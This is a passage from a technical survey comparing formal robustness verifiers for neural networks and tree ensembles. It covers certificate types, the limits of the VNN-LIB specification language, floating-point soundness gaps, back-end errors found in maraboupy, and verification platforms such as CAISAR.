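| Norm | Any usual norm for one tree, mainly l∞ for ensembles | Mainly l∞, with looser bounds for l2 | The norm used for the constant, often l2 | Depends on the noise, l2 for Gaussian |
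| Positive result | Proof | Proof | Proof | Probabilistic certificate |
| Counterexample | Yes, if the search is complete | Yes, if the search is complete | No | No |
| Radius | Exact for one tree, usually found by repeated queries for ensembles | Found by repeated queries | Calculated directly | Calculated directly |
| Error probability | None | None | None | Chosen in advance, often 0.001 |
| If undecided | Timeout or inconclusive bound | Timeout or inconclusive bound | Radius too small | Abstention or radius too small |
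| Model covered | The tree or ensemble | The network | The network | The smoothed classifier |

"None" in the error probability row assumes exact arithmetic and correct software. The row excludes the chance that a deployed smoothed classifier, which also samples, returns a different class from the exact smoothed classifier.

### Differences that can mislead a user

How a proof was found mostly does not matter to the user. If two sound verifiers prove the same network robust on the same box, the user can rely on either proof, even if one took a second and the other an hour.

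When a proof fails, the interface should show whether the verifier found a counterexample or only reached an inconclusive bound. In Li and colleagues' formal definition, a verifier returns only "true" or "false", with no reason for a "false". For the network with a narrow dip in the first section, a Lipschitz verifier returns "false" at a radius of 0.1, while a ReLU verifier proves robustness. Displaying the Lipschitz result as "not robust" would therefore be wrong.

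An interface that reported a radius without its norm could also make a weak result look strong, because on images an l2 radius guarantees only a far smaller l∞ radius. Comparing radii from different methods could rank models in the wrong order. Girard-Satabin and colleagues noted in 2022 that results from different methods may not be directly comparable, which was one of their reasons for building a common platform.

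Smoothing gives probabilistic certificates, so each time a program repeats a failed query, the chance of a false certificate grows. The program therefore has to divide the allowed error among its attempts. It can repeat a query with a sound deterministic verifier any number of times without this risk.

A single tool can also offer guarantees of different strengths. Kaulen and colleagues describe NNV, a VNN-COMP entrant that normally computes the set of outputs a network can produce. For larger networks, NNV also has an option that uses conformal prediction, which sets a range from sampled outputs and gives only probabilistic guarantees. Such a guarantee usually concerns an input drawn at random, so a rare adversarial input can still produce an output outside the range. In smoothing, the error rate is the chance that the certificate itself is wrong, and a correct certificate covers every input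 within the radius.

VNN-COMP's scoring classes a result as "holds", "violated" or undecided (including timeouts and errors). It has no separate category for probabilistic results. Alberti and colleagues' tables of CAISAR results have similar categories. A developer who connected a smoothing program to such an interface would need to add fields for the error probability, the noise and the classifier that the certificate covers.

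### What the standard language cannot express

Most network verifiers read properties in VNN-LIB, the language used at VNN-COMP. Alberti and colleagues describe its specifications as lists of linear constraints that must all hold. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the version used in the 2025 contest also allowed alternatives, only one of which must hold. Robustness specifications need alternatives because the network may assign a counterexample to any of the other classes.

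The specification language allows only linear constraints. These can describe a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate, but no finite list of them can exactly describe an l2 ball, because its surface is curved. If the user encloses the ball in a box, a verifier may find a counterexample that lies in the box but outside the ball. The l2 certificates for Lipschitz networks and smoothed classifiers therefore have no exact equivalent in this language.

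VNN-LIB also has no way to express that a class has a probability above one half under random noise. To find a radius, the user has to run several queries with different boxes. The files are also long. A box around an ImageNet image with 150,528 values needs 301,056 limits, and a person is unlikely to notice if one is wrong.

Units cause another problem, which researchers call the embedding gap. One ACAS Xu property requires a score to stay below 1,500, but the network works with rescaled scores, so the property given to the verifier has to use 3.991. VNN-LIB does not record the conversion, so if someone converts the value incorrectly, a verifier can produce a valid proof of the wrong property. For an image classifier, the same mistake could turn a radius of 8/255 of the pixel range into one of 8 times the range. CAISAR addresses the problem by including the conversion in the specification.

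ONNX, the file format for networks, has an operator called If that can represent a decision tree's tests. Alberti and colleagues report that verifiers rarely support it, because they often have to split the formula and prove each branch separately. CAISAR therefore moves only simple arithmetic into the graph. This probably also explains why it has a separate route for boosted trees, though Alberti and colleagues give no reason.

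### Proofs about real numbers

VNN-LIB uses the arithmetic of real numbers, while computers run networks in rounded, floating-point arithmetic. An artificial example shows how the two can disagree. Suppose a network computes its margin as

((x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216) − 0.5.

With real numbers, the margin is x − 0.5. If x lies between 0.9 and 1.2, the margin is between 0.4 and 0.7, so the answer is always class A. But just above 16,777,216, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 2 apart. If the computer rounds after every step, an input of 0.9 gives a sum of 16,777,216 and a margin of −0.5, so the answer is class B. An input of 1.1 gives a sum of 16,777,218 and a margin of 1.5, so the answer is class A. The proof that the answer is always class A, though correct for real numbers, therefore doesn't hold for the program.

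Few networks contain such a large constant, but smaller rounding errors can change the result in cases close to a boundary. PyRAT's developers state that its bounds allow for floating-point errors. An interface that offers PyRAT alongside an exact SMT solver should show which arithmetic each proof covers, because the solver's result may be exact for the formula but not apply to the network as the computer runs it.

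### Wrong answers from the back ends

A platform also inherits the errors of its back ends. When Alberti and colleagues compared verifiers on ACAS Xu, maraboupy, the Python version of Marabou, returned false counterexamples. After CAISAR added the rescaling step to the network, maraboupy reported violations of three properties that hold. It reported a violation of a fourth property even without that step, although Marabou itself proved the property in 83 seconds.

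During the runs on the fourth property, maraboupy issued warnings about floating-point accuracy. CAISAR writes numbers in 64-bit precision while the ACAS Xu networks use 32-bit, and Alberti and colleagues think this mismatch may explain the contradiction. They also found that Marabou and maraboupy support different sets of operations, and reported the inconsistency to the developers.

These errors would not count as unsoundness in the usual sense, because maraboupy rejected true properties but did not prove false ones. GloRo's reference implementation, however, issued false certificates, a documented soundness failure described in the section on Lipschitz networks.

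A platform can detect false counterexamples with little computation by running the model on them, as VNN-COMP's organisers do. False proofs are harder to detect because they come with no single input to test. Running a second verifier may expose a false proof, as long as the two tools do not share the same faulty code or wrong assumption about arithmetic.

### Other toolboxes

Li and colleagues provide an open-source toolbox with more than 20 methods for verifying networks and training them to be robust. It is mainly for comparing methods on the same models and datasets, while CAISAR is for users who have their own model and a property to verify. Like the survey's classification, the toolbox covers only neural networks.

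In 2022, Girard-Satabin and colleagues compared CAISAR with two earlier platforms, DNNV and ProDeep. DNNV converts networks and properties into the formats different verifiers need. ProDeep puts several verifiers behind one graphical interface but offers only the properties those verifiers already support. Both platforms appear limited to neural networks. PySCIPOpt-ML accepts both trees and networks, but it gives them to one general solver instead of choosing a specialised verifier for each.

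Alberti and colleagues say the field focuses on local robustness because other properties are hard to state for images and text. They add that VNN-LIB's developers designed it mainly for local robustness. The weaker support for trees may have a similar cause. VNN-COMP tests only neural networks, so a team gains nothing in the contest by building a better connection to a tree verifier. This is an inference from how the contest works, and the platforms' developers may instead have had users who needed networks first.
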